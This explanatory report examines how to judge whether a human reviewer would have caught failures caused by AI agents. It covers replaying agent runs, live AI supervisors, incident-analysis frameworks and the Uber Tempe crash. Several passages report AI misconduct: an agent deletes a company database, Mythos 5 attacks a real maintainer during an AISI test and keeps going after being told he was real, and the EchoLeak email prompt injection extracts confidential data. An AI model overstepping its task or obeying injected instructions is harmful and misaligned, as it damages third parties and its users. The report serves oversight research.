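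For the same reason, a simulated reviewer needs time to decide. Suppose someone simulates the engineer from the invented case by starting with the deletion command on her screen and asking whether it is safe. Like the pilots in the simulator, this reviewer already knows which moment matters. The real engineer would have had to become suspicious of "billing-test-old", look inside the database and understand what she found while working through about sixty commands.

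If such a check takes 40 seconds, checking all sixty commands would take 40 minutes, compared with four minutes at her usual pace, so she would have checked only a few. A realistic simulation needs a rule for which commands she would have checked, and that rule has to come from how she worked before the loss. Otherwise hindsight bias can enter through the simulation's design.

How much time a reviewer has also depends on the kind of review. If the agent waits for approval, the engineer can take as long as she likes, and the limit is how much attention she chooses to give. But if the agent acts while she watches, she has to react in time, like the driver, and a deletion that takes two seconds may finish before she can stop it.

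### Why reviewers of text and code are harder to simulate

No comparable validated model appears to exist for people who review text or code. Part of the reason is that a driving simulation can use physics to calculate the impact speed from a response time and a braking rate. The outcome of the engineer's review depends on whether she understands what a database contains, and no equation links the seconds she spends on a command to that understanding.

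It is also harder to say when a command becomes surprising. Engström and colleagues' annotators could rely on expectations that nearly all drivers share, for example that a car with no reason to brake will keep going. But whether "billing-test-old" surprises an engineer depends on what she knows about her company's databases.

Driving researchers also have far more failures to learn from. The American study recorded about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes, with cameras filming both the road and the driver. A company may have a year of an engineer's verdicts, but only a few known failures among them and no record of the times she nearly approved something harmful.

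In the invented case, the automatic approver is the nearest thing to a reference human, since the company trained it to predict the engineer's verdicts. Using it to judge whether she would have refused the deletion would be circular, because it has already predicted that she would not. A separate model, trained on her verdicts and given the terminal output she would have seen, might do better, but the company would have to show that it predicts her behaviour on failures as well as on routine commands.

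The history of the UN models suggests that this test is essential. An earlier study had tried both models on ordinary highway traffic, but only tests on near-crashes showed how late the fixed-delay model brakes in an emergency. A simulated engineer could likewise match nearly all of the real engineer's routine approvals and still be wrong about the deletion. To check for this, the company could plant harmful commands in the real engineer's work and see whether the model predicts which ones she refuses and how long she spends on each.

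## Replaying the runs of AI agents

The engineer is hard to simulate, but the company can rerun the agent she supervised because it is a program. An agent built on a language model chooses each action based on the text it is given, which includes its instructions, its earlier commands and their results. Investigators can restore that text and the machines the agent was working on to their state before the mistake. They can then make one change, such as refusing a command, and let the agent continue. This kind of replay tests whether an objection would have stopped the failure. Blind re-review does not test this last step of a catch.

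### What a replay needs

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the program SymTrace, which saves the task, the starting state, the configuration, the order of events, and every request to a model or tool along with its result. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the system and supplies the recorded results up to a chosen step instead of calling the models and tools again. If a request before that step differs from the record, the replay stops. From that step onwards, the models and tools run live.

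Replaying a run depends on resetting everything the agent changed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier point may repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. In the invented case, the invoices no longer exist, so the company would have to build a stand-in database and keep the replay away from its real systems.

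A replay can go differently from the original run even when the starting state is restored exactly, because a model's output is partly random and outside services change. Luan and colleagues replayed 536 failed runs from just before the step where annotators had located the failure. The same failure recurred in 81% of replays, compared with 68% of attempts that started from the beginning. In one replay, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run.

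Luan and colleagues also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, with the model's randomness setting at zero, and 39 failed at least once. A rerun can also succeed by luck. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The system never found the weather data, but on a rerun it guessed from general patterns and gave the accepted answer, 30%. A single success after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change helped.

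### Causal repair and the placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a placebo to separate the effect of a change from this kind of luck. In its simulated back office for an online retailer, small AI models called workers handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. When a worker fails a task, another model reads the whole record and selects one step and one replacement action. The test then has four stages.

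1. Restore the office to its state just before that step, checking that every recorded result recurs exactly.
2. Carry out the replacement action and let the same worker continue alone, five times.
3. Restore the office again, carry out the worker's original action at the same step, and let it continue five times. This is the placebo.
4. Check each final state against the correct one, with refunds right to the cent.

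The score is the difference between the two success rates:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

Canale and Soulis discarded failures from which the worker often recovered without help, leaving 62. Thirteen models diagnosed them. The best, xAI's Grok 4.7, achieved a causal repair of +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), but no difference between models was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

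The placebo matters because workers often recover on a second attempt. When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and replayed the worker's own action, the worker succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have appeared to fix more than a quarter of the failures. The two success rates must come from the same step, because recovery also depends on where the replay starts. When models chose a step in the first quarter of a run, the placebo succeeded 19% of the time, whereas replaying the final action always reproduces the failure.

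In one case, a worker had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds, but the email it sent at step 43 of 44 lacked required information. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email, and the worker then succeeded in four or five of the five continuations, compared with one under the placebo. Another model changed the amount of the last refund, one step earlier, and the worker then failed all five times. When the worker repeated its own refund instead, it succeeded three times out of five, presumably because it wrote a better email on the second attempt. The change to the refund therefore scored −60 points.

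Five continuations are enough to estimate an average over 62 failures, but too few to judge one incident. Even if all five succeed, the true success rate could be as low as about 57%. Diagnoses also vary. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice, it chose the same step both times in 74% of them. Its overall score changed by less than four points, but its score on a single failure changed by 21 points on average. Someone investigating a single incident, such as a lost database, would need many more continuations and several independent diagnoses.

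### Labels and the last-step shortcut

Failure attribution is the task of naming the step that caused a failure. Most earlier tests of it compare a model's answer with an annotator's label. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that a rule that ignores what happened in the run can score well on such tests. Always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on sets of runs where most failures are omissions, meaning that the agent stopped before finishing.

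The last-step rule succeeds because an omission has no step that made the goal unreachable, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. When Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures by replay, only 66 (11.1%) had a step after which success was impossible. On failures with such a step, the rule did little better than chance. Telling one judge model about the convention raised its accuracy on one set from 41% to 85%, although it was given no other new information about the runs.

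The shortcut of always intervening at the last step loses its advantage under replay. When Canale and Soulis made OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol do this in every run, the model's causal repair fell from +45.2 to +28.1 points. They also scored each model by how often it chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first by that measure but eighth by causal repair.

Labels also mark only one decisive step, though a failure can have more than one. If a worker skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the amount could save the run. In Luan and colleagues' data, all three annotators chose the same step in 74% of failures. Wang and colleagues had an AI model trace 88 failures to their origin, and in 37 of them it placed the origin earlier than the step human annotators had labelled decisive.

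The step that matters for a reviewer is one where they could have objected. The engineer could have refused a deletion at step 60, but she may never have seen the misreading at step 10 that led to it. If an agent stops early without saying so, she may have no command to refuse.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

*ReplayRCA* also tests models as live supervisors of the same runs. A supervisor follows a run from the start and sees each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before the worker carries it out. It can let the action proceed or replace it with another, but can intervene only once per run. It does not know how the run will end, and the test mixes 25 successful runs with the 62 failures. This puts the supervisor in roughly the engineer's position, while a model that diagnoses the failure afterwards is in the investigator's position because it sees the whole run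 and knows that something went wrong.

Four models did both jobs on the 62 failures.

| Model | Causal repair, after the fact | Causal repair, live | Difference (95% interval) | Failing runs where it intervened live | Successful runs where it intervened live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to +6) | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
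| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to +7) | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 (−8 to +14) | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's drop was statistically significant. The intervals for the other three are wide enough to include a moderate gap, so the experiment shows that success at explaining can differ from success at preventing, but not how often it does.

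The limited choice of steps does not seem to explain Sol's drop, because 90% of its valid after-the-fact diagnoses already named an irreversible action. Live, Sol tended to intervene early, and in 40% of the failing runs it used its one intervention before the step it named in its own diagnosis. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the worker look something up instead of correcting the action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. A worker could read the right document and still make the mistake later, when the supervisor had no intervention left.

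Knowing that a run failed also changes what a reader looks for, much like hindsight bias in people. Wang and colleagues report that 72% of 95 failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. But the AI annotator that found this evidence had information that the runs had failed, so finding such evidence in a log is not enough to classify a failure as AI-only.

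The table also shows that a supervisor can object to a run without catching the failure. All four supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, yet their interventions raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 points. Someone who counted objections would have credited them with catching nearly every failure. However, a run counts as a success only if the worker completes the whole task correctly, so an intervention that prevented a wrong refund would not raise the success rate if the worker then forgot the email. An investigator of the lost invoices should count the replays in which the invoices survive, whether or not the agent finishes clearing out the test data.

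DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, was one of the two best live supervisors, although it had produced 41 of the 62 failures as a worker. Its interventions raised the success rate on failing runs by 43.5 points. As a supervisor it could reason at length before answering, which it could not do as a worker. A checker that uses the same model as the agent therefore need not repeat the agent's mistakes, at least when the checker can reason for longer.

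Of the 25 successful runs, 18 came from a stronger worker that produced none of the failures, so a supervisor might have recognised the weaker workers by their style and intervened without understanding their runs. Canale and Soulis tested this by adding six successful runs from the weaker workers. Supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of their readings of the weaker workers' successful runs and 18% of their readings of the stronger worker's, whereas relying on style would have produced more false alarms on the weaker workers' runs.

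Other limits are harder to remove. The supervisors were AI models, and the gap between explaining a failure and preventing it may be larger or smaller for people. The workers made honest mistakes and did not try to hide them. They were also small models in a synthetic office, where a program could check every result. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from the stronger worker, but 210 attempts yielded only three that it tended to repeat, and it recovered from those in most replays. The invoice deletion could also be a failure that the agent would rarely repeat, so the company should first rerun the session several times to see how often the agent tries to delete the database.

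### The AI Security Institute's replays

Replays can also test whether better information would have changed an agent's behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. The model had described the maintainer as simulated. According to AISI (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

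In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the run from just before the attack. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary, so the investigators edited that summary and let the model continue from it. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. The edits added one to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Separately, the investigators asked the model direct questions about the same situation.

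With more information in the summary, the model more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and fell outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. A reviewer therefore probably would not have stopped the attack by only telling the agent about the maintainer, but usually would have by clearly forbidding it. An instruction from a user might carry more weight than a line in a summary, but the experiment did not test this.

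The gap between the model's answers and its actions matters to anyone who uses a model in place of a reviewer, because asking the model whether a reviewer should refuse a command may give a different result from having it review the whole session. Simulation can also distort behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it so often recognised that its surroundings were simulated.

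### Putting people in the live track

Human reviewers could replace the live supervisor in *ReplayRCA* with few changes. The models' prompt contains the task, the available tools, the run so far and the pending action, and a person could read the same text. The reviewers' interventions would then be tested with the same continuations and placebo as a model's. This would measure all three steps of a catch at once.

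Some rules would have to change for the replay to resemble ordinary work. Most runs would have to be harmless to reproduce the prevalence effect, but 71% of the runs in the live track were failures. Real reviewers can usually refuse more than once and tell the agent why, but *ReplayRCA* allows one replacement action and removes any message to the worker. Reading time would also need a limit. An average failed run is about 14,000 tokens, or perhaps 10,000 words, which would take a careful reader about 40 minutes. An engineer who spends four seconds on each command reads only a fraction of the run.

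To compare how well people explain failures with how well they prevent them, the company would need two groups, because nobody can supervise a run as if for the first time after diagnosing it. One group would supervise the runs live, and the other would diagnose them from the complete records, knowing which runs had failed.

In the invented case, the company could combine a replay with the blind re-review in which six of ten engineers refused the deletion. Suppose it replays the session 20 times with a refusal at that point, and the invoices survive 15 times. The catch probability is then about 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. In the other five replays, the agent might reword the command and get it approved, so the result depends on how those later commands are reviewed. A rule that refuses every further deletion would save the invoices each time, and a rule that approves everything would make the first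 refusal look useless. The best choice is to have an engineer who refused the first command review the rest of the session.

Replay shows whether an intervention would have worked, but not whether a person would have made it, so the 0.6 can come only from evidence about people. If the invoices survive every replay that includes a refusal, but nine in ten engineers would have approved the deletion, the failure is still very probably one that humans share.

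## Root-cause frameworks from medicine and engineering

A company that has just lost data is more likely to start with an incident review than with blind reviewers or a replay of the session. Such reviews use methods from aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where investigators have asked for decades whether someone would have caught a failure. Their methods for answering that question differ greatly.

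### The substitution test

In 1995 Johnston, a human factors specialist and training captain at Aer Lingus, proposed a thought experiment for judging people whose unsafe acts contributed to an accident. *Consequences 7*, a guide to the fair treatment of staff after errors, explains that the judges imagine replacing the person with someone from the same work area who has comparable qualifications and experience. They then ask whether the substitute would probably have acted differently, given how events unfolded and "were perceived by those involved in real time".

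The substitution test is part of just culture, in which organisations excuse honest mistakes but not reckless conduct. The psychologist James Reason included it in a series of questions about blame. If an equally motivated and competent peer could have made the same error, the person is probably blameless. If not, investigators consider other explanations, such as poor training, before negligence.

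Suppose the company in the invented case puts the engineer back in charge of approvals, and she lets a second harmful deletion through. A manager who applies the substitution test is estimating the catch probability for engineers like her, usually without data. Even a good estimate would not settle whether to blame her. In the lawsuit over the trauma scan, 19 of the 31 blind reviewers reported the fractured tenth vertebra, so a substitute would probably have reported it too, but few people would call the 12 who missed it negligent.

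The manager also knows what the deletion destroyed. Johnston's wording focuses on how things looked at the time, and Reason's version has peers decide, but neither requires hiding the outcome from them, so hindsight can still distort the answer. The manager may also have a personal interest in concluding that "any competent engineer would have refused", because that draws attention away from the missing backup. A company can avoid both problems by giving the session to real substitutes who don't know how it ended, which turns the test into a blind re-review.

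### Barriers and Swiss cheese

In a barrier analysis, investigators name a hazard and what it could harm, then list every physical, administrative or procedural barrier between the two. They ask whether each barrier existed, whether it was in use and why it did not stop the harm. For the lost invoices, the list might look like this.

| Barrier | State on the day | Chance that it would have saved the invoices |
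|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent may delete | None | Near certain, if they covered this database |
| Automatic approver | In use, but allowed the command | None, as it stood |
| Engineer's approval | Removed when the approver took over | About 45%, from the re-review and replays |
| Backup | None | Near certain, if it was recent and the agent could not delete it |

*Would a human have caught it?* concerns only the third row. The engineer's approval might have saved the invoices, but the first and last barriers would have worked whether or not anyone noticed the danger. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter of Chris Johnson's handbook on accident investigation, recommends using barrier analysis to broaden and deepen a chart of the events before investigators decide which events were causes.

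Reason's Swiss cheese model illustrates the same idea. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, and its holes are where failures get through. Harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from what people do at the time, and others from older conditions such as understaffing or poor design. An AI-only failure passes through a hole in the AI's slice where the human slice is solid, while a shared failure passes through holes in the same place in both slices.

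In Reason's Swiss cheese model, three slices that each let through 10% of failures would together let through one in 1,000 only if their holes were independent. Reason's own account gives grounds to doubt that they are, since one management decision to cut staff can open holes in several slices at once. Cases that are hard for both AI and people have the same effect.

Other safety researchers object to the Swiss cheese model itself. In an article for IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, Hollnagel and Macleod argue that simple cause-and-effect models no longer suit complex plants run by people. Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* likewise groups Swiss cheese with falling dominoes as a chain-of-events model. For AI review, the practical problem is that the layers of defence affect one another, because automation bias can make the human reviewer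 miss more errors.

### RCA2 and the strength of a remedy

Hospitals usually investigate serious harm through root cause analysis, in which a team reconstructs an event, identifies what contributed to it and recommends changes. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) set out a revised version. The second A stands for "action", because its expert panel considered analysis without action a waste of time. A team of four to six people starts within 72 hours. People involved in the event are interviewed but do not serve on the team. The team compares what happened with what should have happened and investigates why each difference occurred.

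The panel rejects "human error" as a root cause. It argues that if a well-trained, well-meaning person makes an error in their usual environment, something in the system made the error easier, and the next person could make it too. This assumes the answer to the substitution test. The assumption helps investigators find hazards, but a single error doesn't prove it. If 90% of engineers would refuse a command, 10% would still approve it, and an investigator who sees only one approval cannot tell this command from one that nearly everyone would approve.

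RCA2 also ranks remedies by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. "Stronger" actions include connectors that cannot fit the wrong tube. Extra staff, a lighter workload and checklists are "intermediate", while training, warnings and new policies are "weaker". In the invoice case, software that refuses to delete any database without a backup would be a stronger action, and an email reminding engineers to be careful would be a weaker one.

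The panel ranks human review in two places. It classes a double check, where one person reviews another's drug dose calculation, as weaker, and redundancy, where two nurses calculate the dose independently, as intermediate. So an engineer who reviews commands marked "approved" would be a weaker remedy than one who judges them without seeing the approver's verdict. The eye-tracking study of breast-screening readers supports that order. When the readers could see the AI's prompts, they caught far fewer of the cancers it had missed.

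The ranking comes from long-standing principles of safety engineering, and the panel gives no figures for how much harm each kind of action prevents. Evidence that root cause analysis reduces harm is thin. The National Patient Safety Foundation concedes that the method's success has been inconsistent, and that the same or similar events have recurred in hospitals that had already analysed them. The analysis may still have made those events rarer, but finding out would take a comparison with similar hospitals that did not carry out such analyses. The panel wants teams to measure whether each action worked, but the annual measures it suggests for a whole programme mostly count things like actions completed on time, and none counts harmed patients.

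*The Detection, Reduction and Mitigation of Failure in Safety-Critical Systems* (Johnson, 2000) describes what happened when London Underground relied on catching fires instead of preventing them. Managers regarded fires as inevitable and trained staff to detect and respond to them, but did not deal with the rubbish that had built up in key areas. Small fires continued until the disaster at King's Cross station.

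### Why the control seemed adequate

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) partly to stop investigators from settling on one cause. Her slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call that habit "root cause seduction". It gives people an illusion of control, and they keep fixing symptoms while the same accident recurs. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* argues that the best models go beyond blame and help engineers learn about every factor involved, including social and organisational ones.

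In a CAST analysis, investigators map who or what was supposed to control the hazard, from the software up to senior management. For each controller they record its responsibilities, the feedback it received and its picture of the situation. They then ask why its decisions seemed reasonable at the time.

For the lost invoices, the approver's picture of the database came from a request to clear out test data and the word "test" in the database's name. It had no feedback about the contents. One level up, the managers who replaced the engineer with the approver might have compared its verdicts with hers, found that nearly all of them matched and concluded that it was safe. But she approved almost everything, so a high match rate was weak evidence that the approver was safe. An investigator who asked only whether she would have refused this deletion might never discover that the company had relied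 on a poor measure of safety.

CAST does not estimate how likely a reviewer was to catch a failure, so it cannot show whether putting the engineer back would have saved the invoices. Its results also depend on what investigators consider part of the system. Hollnagel and Macleod include STAMP, the Leveson model that CAST is based on, among the ready-made models that shape an analysis without investigators noticing. They sum up this problem as "What You Look For Is What You Find".

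### Putting a number on the reviewer

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will make a mistake. Engineers developed it mainly for nuclear plants, where risk assessments need that probability for operators. An early method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), gave error rates for small tasks such as reading a gauge. SPAR-H, a simpler successor, starts from a base error rate and multiplies it by factors for working conditions.

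US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance divides a SPAR-H calculation into five steps. The analyst decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both, rates the conditions, calculates the adjusted error probability, allows for dependence on earlier errors and checks that the result is not implausibly low. The 2005 SPAR-H manual sets the base error rate at 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action. It lists eight conditions to rate, including available time, stress, complexity and the quality of displays.

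Suppose an analyst applies this to the engineer, who has to recognise within a few seconds that the deletion is dangerous. That is diagnosis, so the base rate is 0.01. The analyst rates her time as "barely adequate", which has a multiplier of 10, and the task as "moderately complex", which has a multiplier of 2. If everything else is normal:

0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.20

She would misjudge the command 20% of the time and recognise the danger 80% of the time. But the analyst also has to rate what was on her screen, including the name "billing-test-old". A poor display has a multiplier of 10 and a misleading one has a multiplier of 50. With three conditions worse than normal, simple multiplication can give a probability above one, so the manual uses a different formula, in which *N* is the base rate and *M* is the product of the multipliers:

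chance of error = *NM* / (*N*(*M* − 1) + 1)

| Rating of the display | *M* | Chance of error | Chance of recognising the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| Poor | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Misleading | 1,000 | 91% | 9% |

Whether the analysis finds that the engineer would probably have recognised the danger therefore depends on one rating. An analyst who now notices "billing" in the name may think it was clear enough, while one who notices "test" and "old" may call it misleading. An analyst who thought the engineer's time was inadequate would have to set the chance of error to 100%. Hindsight can still influence these ratings, even though the arithmetic looks objective.

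The multipliers don't come from people who approve software commands either. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces most of them to THERP and notes that SPAR-H's main documents do not clearly explain their origin. For its newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC has documented a wider range of data, including plant records, simulator results, experiments from other fields and expert judgement. It also paid PNNL, a US national laboratory, to examine the basis for how IDHEAS-ECA turns working conditions into error probabilities.

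Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows how far off a SPAR-H estimate could be. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so an analyst might adjust only for time and predict a 10% error rate, but the testers approved 86% of the commands. The testers had little at stake, which may explain part of the difference, but SPAR-H also has no multiplier for the prevalence effect. A company could use SPAR-H to identify which conditions to improve, but it should plant commands to measure how often its reviewers catch them.

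The allowance for dependence looks more promising. When a second error is highly dependent on a first, SPAR-H replaces the second person's usual error rate *P* with (1 + *P*)/2. In the eye-tracking study, readers working alone missed 29% of the cancers the AI had missed, and the formula would raise that to about 65%. When they could see the AI's prompts, they missed 61%. This is one small study, so the match could be luck, and the formula concerns human errors in power plants. But it is a better starting point than assuming a reviewer is unaffected by the AI.

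### The dispute over counterfactuals

Some safety researchers think investigators should not ask what someone would have caught. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, argues that saying what people could have done to prevent an accident does not explain what they did. It also makes the past look like a series of choices that they kept getting wrong, when they may have been moving from one task to the next without seeing a choice to make.

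One of Dekker's examples is an airliner that turned towards mountains and crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The manufacturer listed several instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning. He replies that the list proves only that the information was available. Whether the crew could have taken it in depends on what else they were doing and what they expected to see. He also criticises the official investigators for explaining the crew's errors by "hurry", a theme they assembled from remarks spread over more than half an hour.

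Microsoft's *Common traps to avoid*, guidance for software teams, warns against "could have", "should have" and "would have" in incident reviews and states, "You don't learn anything from this speculation." Johan Bergström of Lund University, in a talk transcribed by Adaptive Capacity Labs, names counterfactual reasoning as the first of three traps for investigators. His example is the official report on the Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco in 2013.

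Defenders reply that no one can identify a cause without a counterfactual. Johnson defines a causal factor as something without which the incident would not have happened, and distinguishes it from details that only provide context. *Unfall-Analyse* quotes a similar official definition of a cause as a deficiency whose correction would probably have prevented or reduced the damage.

Microsoft's own main example supports the defenders. Early investigators blamed pilots for a series of accidents in which B-17 crews landed safely and then operated the wrong switch. The military psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found that the switches for the landing gear and the flaps were about three inches apart and worked identically. C-47 transport planes had no such accidents. Chapanis glued a small rubber wheel to one switch and a flap shape to the other, and the accidents stopped. His explanation is a counterfactual,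 that the same pilots would not have made the mistake with different switches. The evidence from the C-47s and the modified cockpits set it apart from speculation.

*Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* analyses in detail a 1999 fire on the cargo ship Nanticoke, which shows why both sides are partly right. An engineer cleaned a generator's fuel filter and tested it for leaks at about 15:00. The chief engineer inspected the generators at 15:15 and found nothing wrong. During a fire drill soon afterwards, he and an assistant kept watch from a control room where they could not see the generator. Sometime after the inspection, fuel sprayed from the filter and caught fire.

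It would be a poor finding that the chief engineer should have noticed the leak, because the fuel had not started to spray when he inspected the generator and he could not see it afterwards. Dekker makes this distinction between information that exists and information a person can observe. Investigators can still usefully ask whether someone with a view of the generator would have raised the alarm sooner. If so, a camera or a different watch position might help next time.

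An accident usually has many causes that pass the counterfactual test, and the test doesn't show which one was primary. Johnson asks this about a gas explosion in Allentown that either a safety valve or proper excavation might have prevented. Similarly, if the engineer would have refused the deletion, her absence was a cause of the loss, but so was the missing backup. Finding that a reviewer would have caught the failure therefore shows that human review would have helped, but not that restoring it is the best remedy.

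Much of the dispute comes from treating three different claims as one. "She could have noticed" means only that the information was there. "She should have noticed" means that she fell short of a standard, which an investigator may have chosen after learning the outcome. "Comparable engineers would have noticed" is a prediction that evidence can disprove. Dekker's criticism is strongest against the first two claims when investigators offer them as explanations. He accepts that counterfactual reasoning may help find ways to prevent future failures, which is the purpose of the third claim.

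His criticism also applies differently when an AI has replaced the reviewer. The engineer never saw the deletion command, so she has no decision to explain, and asking what she would have done can help predict what bringing her back would achieve. The AI approver did make a decision, and saying "it should have blocked the command" doesn't explain that decision, just as saying what a pilot should have done doesn't explain the pilot's error. The company still has to find out what information the approver had and why it allowed the deletion.

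Investigators can still ask how likely a reviewer was to catch the failure, based only on what reviewers could have taken in at the time, and how that likelihood changes under different conditions. For example, what share of engineers would refuse the deletion sixty commands into a session, and how much would that share rise if the screen showed when someone last added a record to the database?

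## Investigations of AI incidents

An investigation starts with preserving the record of what engineers would have seen, because without it nobody can measure what share of them would have refused the deletion. By the time someone notices that the invoices are missing, the session may be weeks old and the approver may be running on a newer model.

### What the record has to hold

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes three kinds of information that help explain why an agent caused harm.

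- Activity logs hold every input and output of the agent and of the software around it, with timestamps. They include the instructions, the files and web pages the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions.
- System documentation gives the exact version of the model, its settings and a log of recent changes. Investigators may also need access to the model itself to rerun the incident.
- Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, what it returned, and its state before, during and after the agent used it.

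One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. The public accounts don't show whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway. These faults have different remedies, and investigators would need the logs to tell which one occurred.

This list is meant to explain the agent's behaviour. To judge whether a human reviewer would have caught the failure, an investigator also needs to know how the approval prompt would have looked, how much of the command would have fitted on the screen, what else would have been visible and how many prompts had come before. In the invented case no prompt appeared, so the company has to reconstruct one from the software the engineer used last year.

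The investigation also has to check whether the reviewer would have seen a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. If a user's own rule would have let the deletion through, that user has no chance of catching it, however good their judgment. The invented engineer approved or refused every command, so she would have seen the prompt.

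The approver's records may not explain every decision. Anthropic's engineers describe an approver with two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, and only the commands it flags go to a second stage that reasons in writing. If the filter lets a deletion through, there is no explanation on file. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real overreaching actions, compared with 17% for both stages together. More than half of the misses were therefore actions that the filter flagged and the second stage released, so investigators can read the reasoning behind them. Written reasoning is still imperfect evidence, because it does not always match how a model reached its answer, as Ezell and colleagues note.

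Developers also keep records for only a limited time. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed with some approved customers to store nothing. A company that discovers its missing invoices at the end of the quarter would need its own copy of the log.

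### What reporting rules ask for

According to Ezell and colleagues, the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Under the third draft of the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, companies that signed the code would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". They would also supply a root cause analysis describing the AI outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not said how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on.

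That wording concerns how the AI came to produce a harmful output, so a developer could satisfy it without asking whether a person would have stopped the output. Public incident databases are even less helpful because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions and rarely contain logs. Most of what is known about human review in real incidents therefore comes from accident investigators, company statements, local officials and the press, whose standards of evidence vary widely.

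### Tempe and the attentive operator

The most careful of these investigations is the NTSB's report on the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, so investigators had to work out what an attentive operator could have done.

They first tested how far away a pedestrian could be seen. Four days after the crash, under the same lighting, one police officer drove the car towards another who was standing in the road with a bicycle, and reported seeing the second officer from 637 feet away. The driver was going 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the result is only weak evidence of what an ordinary driver would have noticed.

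The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was then finishing a curve, where drivers do not usually look outside their lane. The NTSB therefore also used a stricter starting point of 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car reached the straight section, 243 feet from the point of impact and travelling at about 45 mph. Using braking tests from the site, it calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time.

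The driver's true margin was probably a little larger, about 2.6 seconds on the same figures. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes from the time left before impact, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in that time.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It tested no drivers, so it gave no percentage for how likely this was. Average response times in Engström and colleagues' simulator data ranged from about one second to just over three, so most attentive drivers would probably have braked in time, but some might not have.

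The answer is less clear for the operators Uber actually had. The same report finds that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse at it as the system becomes more reliable. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the fatal trip, she looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of relying on automation.

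Uber could have found out how typical the operator's inattention was. Cameras in its test cars filmed the operators, but supervisors said they rarely watched the recordings. A sample of videos from the same stretch of road would have shown what share of operators were looking ahead there. That share would have been an upper limit on the probability that an operator would catch the failure, since an operator who is looking down at the crucial moment cannot respond.

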